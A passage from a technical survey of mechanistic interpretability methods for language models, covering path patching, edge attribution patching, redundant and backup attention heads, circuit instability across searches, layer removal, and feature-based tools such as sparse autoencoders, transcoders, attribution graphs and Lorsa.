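Suppose head A pushes the margin up by an amount a. A later head, B, reads what A wrote and pushes the margin down by 0.75a, much as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of a name that the name movers have copied. Then

margin = a − 0.75a

With a = 2, cutting A's connections has these effects:

| Connection cut | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 |
| A to the output | −1.5 | −2 |
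| A to B | 2 | +1.5 |
| Both | 0 | −0.5 |

Ablating A cuts both connections, so it shows only the net change of 0.5. Measuring only A's direct effect would show the effect of 2, but not what cancels most of it. Testing each connection separately shows both effects and identifies B as the source of the cancellation.

Wang and colleagues made such tests with path patching, which takes four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
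2. Run an altered prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with A's output from the altered prompt, hold all the other heads at their original outputs, and record what reaches B.
4. Run the original prompt once more, giving B the recorded input and letting everything after B respond.

The third run recomputes the MLPs and normalisation steps, so the connection from A to B includes any route through them but none through another head. The experimenter can also change only B's query, key or value. Holding the other heads fixed stops A's backup heads from responding when A's contribution is lost. Heads after B can still compensate for the change in B, unless the receiver is the model's output.

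Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. With two layers, f₀ and f₁, a residual network computes

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route. The experimenter keeps the real prompt on the routes hypothesized to be important and replaces it with another prompt on the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. Each extra layer doubles the number of routes.

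They used this to test the standard account of induction heads, in which a previous-token head labels each token with the one before it, and an induction head finds the matching label and copies the token there. In a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, the routes this account requires explained 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the loss on their own. Adding routes through first-layer heads that read the same token raised the figure to 48.6%, and letting the heads match up to three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%.

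The remaining errors clustered on names and other words that had appeared earlier in the text. One of the two heads also copied words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Adding the routes for this copying brought the figure to 73.5%. Ablating the two heads would have shown that they mattered, but not that the standard account left out most of what they did.

### Scoring every connection

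Each component can read from nearly every earlier one, so a model with n components has about n²/2 connections, which researchers call edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs for the Pythia models in which the 160M model has 156 components (attention heads and MLP layers) and 11,467 edges. The 410M model has 408 components, 2.6 times as many, and 80,581 edges, seven times as many. By the n²/2 estimate, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla would have about 13.5 million edges. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately can nearly triple the number of edges.

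Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges. It estimates the effect of the edge u → v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient of the margin at v's input. If the altered prompt in the example reduces A's output from 2 to 0, the change is −2. The gradient is 1 at the output and −0.75 at B's input, so the estimated effect is −2 for the edge from A to the output and +1.5 for the edge from A to B. These estimates are exact because the example is linear.

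Redundancy can make the estimate inaccurate when a later component stops responding once its input reaches a limit. Suppose heads A and C each write 1, and the margin is the smaller of their sum and 1. The sum is 2, so a small change in either head has no effect, and EAP gives both edges a score of zero. EAP-IG, a variant that uses integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the altered and original activations. If A and C move together from 0 to 1, their sum is below the limit for the first half of the path, so the average gradient is 0.5 and each edge scores −0.5. If only A moves while C stays at 1, A still scores zero. Averaging gradients therefore helps with redundant heads only when their activations are moved together.

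Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in gradient estimates to the response of the later network. The curvature of that whole response was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a correction based on the component alone does not work. They add a second-order term instead:

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

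Here δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. Applying the correction in five small steps cut the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%. A large second-order term relative to the first-order term also identifies the components that most need correcting.

The corrected number still estimates the effect of patching one component alone. For two components i and j, the leading interaction term is δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j. Zhang and Wang leave it out because the number of calculations needed for all pairs of n components grows with n². Like AtP*, their method can therefore miss backups.

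Testing whole sets of paths can also miss redundant heads, because it measures whether a set is sufficient, as faithfulness tests do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical voters who decide by majority. With five voters, any three who agree determine the result. On prompts where GPT-2 small had to continue a range of numbers, the paths through 2 of its 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the behaviour, and those through 8 heads recovered 98.0%. Some of the heads left out may still be able to perform the same function.

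### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for this kind of substitution among whole circuits. In their copying task, a model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and ran the greedy search ACDC three times for each condition. This gave 75 circuits across five models. The last column of the table gives the number of edges two circuits from the same band have in common, divided by the number that appear in either:

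| Model | Heads and MLP layers | Edges | Share kept in a circuit | Overlap between repeat searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 54 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.80 |
| Pythia-160M | 156 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 408 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1B | 144 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 408 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.39 |

Two random circuits of the size found in Pythia-1.4B would overlap by only about 0.014, so the searches find common structure. But only 21–27% of the edges in that model's circuits appeared in all three searches of a band. The circuits still performed equally well; a circuit from one search kept 99–102% of its accuracy when tested on the examples from another.

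Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges that appeared for only one band to the edges common to all five conditions. These additions helped the other bands 81–97% as much as their own. In every model above 70M parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuit.

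The method can detect a real difference. In small transformers trained to copy under one cue and recall a memorised table under another, the edges distinctive to each rule's circuit did not help with the other rule. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models gave much the same result as the copying task.

The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but circuits from more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. The asymmetry did not appear in subject-verb agreement. They did not test for differences between token positions or between signals inside a component.

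Removing a circuit's edges from the full model cut accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most 0.44% for the others. The remaining edges could not do the task, which is evidence against the model containing many independent backup circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore claim only that the search is unstable and that several small subgraphs can reproduce the behaviour. They leave open whether the model has truly separate pathways.

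### Deleting a circuit and searching again

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tested for a backup directly. A sentence beginning "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with a thing or an event. They measured the margin as the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. Using EAP-IG, they found circuits with at least 85% faithfulness in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The Qwen circuit used 1.74% of the edges, and the others used 7–13%.

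They then deleted each circuit's edges and ran the search again. The best new circuit in any model had a faithfulness of 0.0004. Deleting only the 20 highest-scoring edges was almost as damaging:

| Model | Faithfulness after deleting 20 edges | Best circuit found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 |

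Other sets of 20 high-ranking edges left faithfulness at 0.58 or more, so the damage was specific to these edges. The new search adds little to the effect of the deletion itself. With the 20 edges cut and the rest of the model free to respond, the models already behaved almost as they did on the altered prompts. Later components compensated little for the loss, unlike in GPT-2 small, where other heads compensate when the name movers are removed.

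This seems to conflict with the interchangeable circuits in Pythia, but a model with a real backup could produce both results. Suppose the input feeds head A, A feeds both B and C, and either B or C can deliver the answer:

input → A → B → output

input → A → C → output

A greedy search returns one of these circuits, and small differences in the data determine which one. The two work equally well and share one of the five edges they contain between them, an overlap of 0.2. Deleting either circuit removes the connection from the input to A, so the other circuit stops working and a second search finds no circuit, even though C is a perfect substitute for B.

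The animacy circuits may have a bottleneck of this kind. Each pair of prompts differs only in the verb, so all information about the contrast comes from that word. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest-scoring, and cutting it could prevent that information from reaching later substitutes. A more discriminating test would keep the early connections, delete only the later part of the circuit, and check whether other components take over.

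The deletion test is evidence against a second, separate route that carries the contrast from the verb to the output strongly enough to restore the behaviour. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out more widely distributed redundancy, which might require another objective, another dataset or a much larger set of edges to find. They also tested each model only on the prompts it got right, a little under half of the total. When they changed both the sentences and the target words, the original circuits scored 5–52%, compared with 84–94% for the full models, so the finding of no backup applies to a narrow version of the task.

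Their searches were far more repeatable than those in Pythia, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 across three samples of prompts. EAP-IG scores all the edges in the intact model, whereas each edge that ACDC deletes changes its next measurement. But a repeatable ranking doesn't make a circuit unique. In Pythia, the edges that EAP-IG and ACDC chose for the same task overlapped by only 0.28 to 0.60.

### Removing a whole layer

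In the earlier example, two heads can each supply a margin of 3. If they are in the same attention layer, removing the layer lowers the margin by 3, so their redundancy no longer hides their contribution. If they are in different layers, removing either layer has no effect. In GPT-2 small, removing the attention in layer 9 would remove name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together, but leave name mover 10.0 and backups such as 10.2 and 11.2. Later layers can also compensate, as they did when McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers. The researchers chose layers because nobody knew how to group a model's parts into meaningful units, and they expected layers to prove too coarse.

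Research on shrinking models includes much larger experiments, but they remove whole transformer layers, including the MLPs, instead of attention alone. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluated about 53,000 cut-down versions of four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They mostly removed layers in groups of two and computed the interaction effect between pairs of groups the same way it is computed for pairs of heads.

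Except for a few groups that the model can't do without, removing two nearby groups together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone. The excess faded with distance over roughly three to six layers and was close to zero beyond about ten. With six groups removed, the gap between the joint damage and the summed separate damage averaged 50% of the total in Qwen3-1.7B, 31% in Gemma-3-4B and 25% in Llama-3.1-8B.

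Testing layers one at a time can mislead in the same way as testing heads one at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, removing the four layer groups that had the smallest effects when removed individually gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 581% higher than removing the best set of four. This may be because neighbouring layers can compensate for one another. Each removal could also make the remaining layers less able to compensate for the next. Su and colleagues found the same interactions when they replaced each removed layer with its average update, so the loss of a constant offset does not cause them.

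Fitting one linear map to replace a run of neighbouring layers offset part of the interaction. In Llama, this lowered the interaction's share of the damage at the largest removal from 57% to 28%. Unlike self-repair, this correction comes from the experimenter. The result indicates that some of what adjacent layers do together is simple enough for a single matrix to reproduce.

The spacing of skipped layers also matters in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that the model kept 94% of its score on school mathematics when a selection method skipped eight layers but avoided consecutive ones, and 40% when the method allowed consecutive layers. Skipping evenly spaced or random layers also did serious damage, so the choice of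 layers matters as well as their spacing.

The measured importance of a layer also depends on which output the analyst examines. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the prediction at the current token but barely affected predictions for later tokens. Those layers seem to refine the current prediction largely independently of one another. In most of the protein models in *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), late layers similarly have little influence on the computation after them. An analyst who measured only that influence would wrongly conclude that Llama's late layers do very little.

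### Redundant heads in an early layer

Redundancy within a layer can also distort the ranking of heads. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained models with four layers of four heads to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than those used in training. Ye ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient for their weights, and again by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. In one of the ten sorting runs, it was −0.18.

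The disagreement varied with depth. The gradient ranked a sorting head much higher than ablation did in 35 cases, 21 of them in the second layer, and much lower in 31 cases, 17 of them in the last layer. Ye attributes the high gradient ranks to redundancy. Ablating one of the overrated components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them jointly lowered it by 43.8.

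Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the separate results predict, but that ratio divides the joint damage by the average damage from one component, not by the sum. The 35 overrated heads average 3.5 per run, so their separate effects would add up to about 11 points. The joint damage is then about four times the sum, or somewhat less if the group also included MLPs, which is still a large interaction.

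It also makes the gradient ranking look better than Ye suggests. Ye treats single ablation as the true measure of importance, yet the models clearly relied on the heads that the gradient supposedly overrated. On sorting, removing the two most overrated components lowered performance by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated, so single ablation was at least partly responsible for the disagreement between the two rankings. On reversal, the gradient ranking was misleading, because removing the underrated components lowered performance by 36.4 points and removing the overrated ones lowered it by only 10.1.

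Ye's result does not transfer directly to EAP. Ye measured only how sensitive the loss was to small changes in the weights, whereas EAP multiplies a gradient by the change in activation between two prompts. In the earlier example with a limit on the sum, EAP underrated redundant heads by giving them a score of zero. Ye's models are also tiny and trained for a single task. But because so many of the heads that Ye's measure overrated shared a layer, removing that layer's attention would probably have exposed much of the redundancy in one test.

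### What a coarse unit conceals

Pythia-1.4B has 24 attention layers, 384 heads and 80,581 edges. An analyst can feasibly remove each layer in turn, and each result includes any redundancy among the heads in that layer. But heads with opposing roles in the same layer get a single score. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains a name mover (10.0), a backup (10.2) and a head that suppresses the answer (10.7). If their contributions cancelled, removing the layer's attention would have little effect even though all three heads were active.

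A more lenient test can also produce steadier results. Many studies judge a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%. The circuit then looks complete and nearly unique because the test has restored the alternative routes that the search had to choose between.

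Layer removal is better for showing that a behaviour depends on some part of the model, while path patching is better for testing an explanation of how that part works. Even a precise path-patching result does not show that the circuit is the only one. A single edge can carry several signals at once, and Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of learned features would be less ambiguous.

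## Learned features as units of analysis

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to represent one concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The architecture defines heads, connections and layers, but researchers usually have to train an auxiliary network to find features. The extra work could be worthwhile where heads are redundant, because a feature tracks what information is in the residual stream, regardless of which heads wrote it there.

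### Several heads, one direction

In the earlier example, heads A and B could each supply a margin of 3 alone. Suppose they are in the same layer and each writes 3 units along a direction d that stands for "the answer is Mary". A later component reads the total along d and raises the margin by that amount, up to a limit of 3:

feature activation = d · x = 3 + 3 = 6

margin = the smaller of the activation and 3

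| Removed | Feature activation | Margin | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Head A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Head B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Everything along d | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Removing the feature reveals the whole effect, so the analyst doesn't need to know which heads wrote to d or search for the right group of heads.

Removing a single feature can replace removing several redundant heads only if those heads write along the same direction. If one head wrote the same information along a different direction that later components also read, the analyst would have to remove both directions together. The heads must also have finished writing before the feature is removed. If an analyst deleted a "Mary" feature right after layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the backup name movers in later layers could write it again.

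### From autoencoders to attribution graphs

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is one feature's activation, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose logits it raises.

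An SAE shows which concepts are present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder uses the same two equations to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it imitates the layer's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied transcoders to the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer.

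*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and presents the result as an attribution graph. The nodes are the tokens of one prompt, the features active on it and the possible outputs, and each edge gives one feature's direct effect on another. To keep the effects between nodes linear, the method holds the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. It also adds error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so the total matches the original model exactly on that prompt.

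For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph includes a "Texas" feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a graph at first explains only the substitute model. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento", which is stronger evidence than the graph alone.

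An attribution graph describes the intact run, so it has the same weakness as the intact-model scores that Gong and colleagues studied. A backup feature that fires only when another feature is absent has zero activation in that run, so it gets no node.

### Why a head attends where it does

The early graphs froze the attention patterns, so they did not show why the model attended to one word and not another. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph showed a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which means only that the model attended to that word and copied it.

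Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with query-key attribution. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at the query position and the residual stream at the key position. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_j) + terms for biases and errors

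Here a_i and u_i are the activation and direction of feature i at the query position, and b_j and v_j are those of feature j at the key position. The analyst ranks the feature pairs by size and picks out the largest.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, one group of heads first marked "Sally" as following "Aunt". The heads that later copied the name combined a preference for any name with a preference for names of aunts and uncles. When the prompt named "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary", two feature matches contributed separately, one between "Mary" and "token after Mary" and the other between "name of aunt or uncle" and itself.

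Several matches inside one score can produce redundancy of their own. Suppose the first pair contributes 4 to the score for "Sue", the second contributes 3, and the only competing token has a score of 1. The softmax then gives these attention weights:

| Pairs removed | Score for "Sue" | Attention to "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.998 |
| "Mary" pair | 3 | 0.88 |
| "Aunt or uncle" pair | 4 | 0.95 |
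| Both | 0 | 0.27 |

The separate drops add up to about 0.16, while the joint drop is 0.73. Query-key attribution would list both pairs, because it calculates their contributions to the attention score without removing anything. But it does not explain how tokens compete for attention. A head may attend to one token mainly because the others scored low, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features responsible for those low scores.

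They also measure which heads carry each edge of the graph. This is hard with transcoders, because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and consider only edges between neighbouring layers. For a source feature s and a target feature t, head h's share of an edge is

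a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) × (h's attention weight from t's position to s's position)

where W_O and W_V belong to h. Summing these shares over heads gives the part of the edge that passes through attention.

To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with large shares in the "Aunt Sally" example, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from those heads' key inputs and left it in place for the rest of the model. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

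They needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of the others. They suspect that without freezing, later heads start attending to the name when the first ones stop, as in the Hydra effect. They mention this only in a footnote and leave a proper study for later. But it suggests that knowing the right feature does not remove the problem of backup heads, because heads that the experimenter left alone can still respond to the change.

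The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another set did so if they didn't. The model did not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question. Changing "yellow" to "red" only in these heads' query inputs flipped the answer from yes to no. Amplifying the output of a single head from either set could also flip the answer.

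### Heads with one job and heads with several

An attention head may do something different on other prompts, even when analysts know why it attended to a token on one prompt. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to examine attention patterns, feature attributions and plots of each head's internal activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku across ordinary text.

One early head was already known to track line width by attending from each line break to the previous one. It also connects the parts of split years and long words. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", for example, and the head attends from the second part to the first. It similarly links "interpret" and "ability". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues examined. Researchers call a head with several distinct behaviours polysemantic.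 Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed that the head responded strongly to years from 1000 to 1986 but not to later ones.

Another head had looked like a specialist in multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it seems to find and copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, including answer options, sentiment labels and speakers in a dialogue. The features marking relevance point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one broad behaviour, but they are not sure because they checked only a handful of examples and could not describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it on the rest.

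Luger and colleagues only partly understood a third head, whose most-attended tokens were places, people and teams with no obvious pattern. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, though one was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's queries for a country pointed away from its keys for that country's cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and were unrelated to its keys for cities elsewhere. But many of the head's examples in ordinary text did not fit this pattern.

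These cases make ablations harder to interpret. Removing the line-width head on a task about dates would measure only one of its three functions, so a small effect would not show that the head is unimportant. Removing it on ordinary text might have a large effect, but that would not show which function was responsible.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the stream. If it responds to two unrelated concepts, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. Superposition is this sharing of a set of units by several concepts. A head can write to many directions, so it can use a separate direction for each of its behaviours, and later layers can distinguish them without other heads. Luger and colleagues therefore point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. They have not established whether the line-width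 head involves superposition.

Attention superposition means that one behaviour is spread across several heads and is hard to recognise in any of them alone. It differs from redundancy. Suppose three heads each write 2 units along a direction, and a later component responds only when the total reaches 5. Ablating any one head stops the response. If the component instead responds at a total of 1, any one head is enough, so ablating a single head has no effect. Mapping which heads write to the direction gives the same result in both cases.

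The evidence for attention superposition in real models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model. The transcoders move each feature between positions using a weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. When each feature was limited to one head, the transcoders typically needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. The researchers took this as moderate evidence for superposition.

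Luger and colleagues at Anthropic suspect that some behaviours make no sense in any one attention head and become clear only when several are viewed together, but they say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. Toy models can produce such behaviours, though nobody knows whether those models resemble real heads. The heads that jointly handle line breaks don't qualify, because each is understandable alone.

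### Splitting attention into smaller units

Researchers would like an equivalent of transcoders for attention, with each unit doing one thing. The simplest approach is to train an SAE on the output of an attention layer. Each feature combines contributions from every head in the layer, as in the two-head example. Jermyn and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs and found them only moderately useful, because they often resembled features already in the graph. The features also are not tied to specific heads and cannot explain where the heads attend.

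Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, imitates the whole layer, including its attention patterns. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 heads become about 32,000, with 128 active. Each small head reads one number from every source position and writes along one direction:

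z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

output at position i = z_i w_o

Here w_v is the direction the head reads, w_o is the direction it writes, and the layer's output is the sum of the active heads' outputs.

For "36+62=", three of the small heads in Llama together identified the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads did the same for 62. In an automated test on Pythia-160M, the small heads were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. They had 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties.

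About a quarter of the learned units drew on several of the original heads, which He and colleagues count as evidence of attention superposition. But one of their examples, a unit that copies "you" in repeated phrases, drew almost equally on two induction heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M. Since both heads do the same job, they could equally well be redundant.

The units are also not fully independent. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 units shares queries and keys, so a layer has only 96 distinct attention patterns. More than half the units never became usefully active.

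A more basic problem comes from letting each unit write along a single direction. The matrix that determines what an ordinary head copies is a sum of simple terms:

W_O W_V = Σ_k σ_k p_k q_kᵀ

Each term reads along q_k, writes along p_k and has strength σ_k. An induction head can copy almost any token, so it needs many terms, while a Lorsa unit has only one. Lorsa therefore splits induction into separate units, and He et al. list ones for copying "you", "ve", surnames and abbreviations. SAEs trained on attention outputs and multi-token transcoders are also limited to one term per unit. Luger et al. argue that a behaviour like induction may make more sense as one unit with many directions, although that unit would be harder to interpret.

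Allowing more directions would mean choosing how many to allow. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural number by grouping features that used the same mix of heads, but they found groups of every size, with no separation between narrow behaviours and broad copying ones.

Public tools now include this kind of decomposition. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could combine Lorsa units with transcoders in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs also show which pairs of features led each unit to attend where it did.

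### Training attention to be sparse

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to untangle. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B after adding a gate to every attention link between two tokens:

gate_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j), and 0 otherwise

Here σ is the logistic function, and a gate of 0 blocks the link completely. Training minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to a target, set 0.02 above the original model's loss for GPT-2 and 0.04 above it for OLMo. Both losses stayed within 0.01 of their targets. GPT-2 ended up with 0.22% of its links open and OLMo with 0.44%.

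The circuits became much smaller. On a prompt that required copying a string of letters, explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer took 61 heads before the extra training and 9 afterwards. Averaged over 20 prompts per task, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction also appeared when the analysis used features. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the effect from the "large" features to the answer "small", while the original needed more than forty.

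Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the original attention was redundant. Their result shows that a model can learn to do without most of its links, but not that its heads were interchangeable before it was trained for sparsity. They also ranked heads by patching them one at a time, which gives low scores to heads that can substitute for each other. An analyst must therefore go far down the list before reaching 90%, and the figure of 61 may partly reflect poor ranking. Joint ablations before and after the sparsity training would show whether it removes these substitutes.

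A sparse circuit also explains the retrained model, which may work differently from the original. Small circuits can mislead even about the model they come from. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* argues this for models with sparse weights, which use a related technique, and warns against judging methods only by how small a circuit they find for a given level of performance.

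### Whether the replacement works like the model

Transcoders raise a similar worry, because training rewards them for the right output, however they compute it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates one such failure in a toy model whose workings are known. Suppose a model computes P from its input in one layer and then Q from P in the next. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to later layers, so it can compute Q from the input in one step. The output is correct, but the graph shows no path from P to Q. An analyst relying on the graph would wrongly predict that the real model could still compute Q if P were removed.

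A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs accurately without recovering its true features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders on a model with known features. The transcoders reproduced its outputs with a normalised error of only 0.01, but their features had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. SAEs did worse, at 0.465. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, which is to penalise a transcoder when its derivatives differ from the original layer's. This would push the transcoder to match the layer's response to small input changes as well as its output.

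Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked the derivatives of existing transcoders and found that some features closely copy a single neuron of the original MLP. Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these copies made up about half of the active features in late layers. The copies also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's derivatives and the model's.

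When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from two random seeds, about 30% of the features in a 32,000-feature dictionary had a close match in the other run, and most of those were copies of neurons. In a dictionary of one million features, only about 2% had a match. A circuit built from the other 98% could look quite different after retraining, so features do not obviously solve the problem Bayat Makou and colleagues found with edges, that many different circuits can account for the same computation.

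The unstable features can still be informative. Some transcoder features fired on particular two-word phrases, which single neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski nevertheless suggest that neurons are a better basis for analysis than most researchers assume, and some researchers argue more broadly that a model's native units are already interpretable.

Error nodes are a more visible problem, because the graph shows where the explanation stops. When Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised the right option in a multiple-choice question, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. The size of the problem depends on the model and the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that, without error corrections, a cross-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only about 50% of prompts from a broad text collection.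 In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for the smallest Qwen3 model matched it on 98.7% of tokens in a much narrower set of prompts.

Better training is slowly reducing the part of a model's computation that learned features fail to capture. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures the fraction of influence from the prompt to the output that avoids error nodes, which represent this missing part. Letting layers share a total of 360 active features per token, instead of giving each layer a fixed number, raised that fraction by 0.04.

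### Compensation among smaller units

If a dictionary contains near-duplicates, features can be redundant in the same way as heads. He et al. list three Lorsa units in one layer of Pythia-160M with the same label, "abbreviations in parentheses". The units may differ in ways the label doesn't capture, but removing one would give weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept.

Models can also compensate for the loss of units much smaller than a head. Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two MLP neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on true-or-false judgements in each of four models with seven to nine billion parameters. As they weakened the signal in those neurons and then reversed it, other neurons that had pushed the model away from the right answer stopped doing so and eventually pushed it towards that answer. The normalisation step's rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response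 they checked.

In the models with two main neurons, slightly changing both moved the later units more than the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the second neuron, which still carries the signal when only the first has changed. Backup heads show the same pattern. Because these neurons are native parts of the model, the experiment does not directly measure compensation among SAE features, but it gives no reason to expect that smaller units will be free of it.

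Removing features in sets can produce large effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) identified small groups of SAE features involved in tasks that a model learned from examples in its prompt. On one task, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The drop in accuracy ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across tasks and types of SAE, so a weak effect may mean only that the SAE represents the behaviour poorly. The experiment removed only whole sets, so it does not show how redundant the features are.

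### Planning features across model sizes

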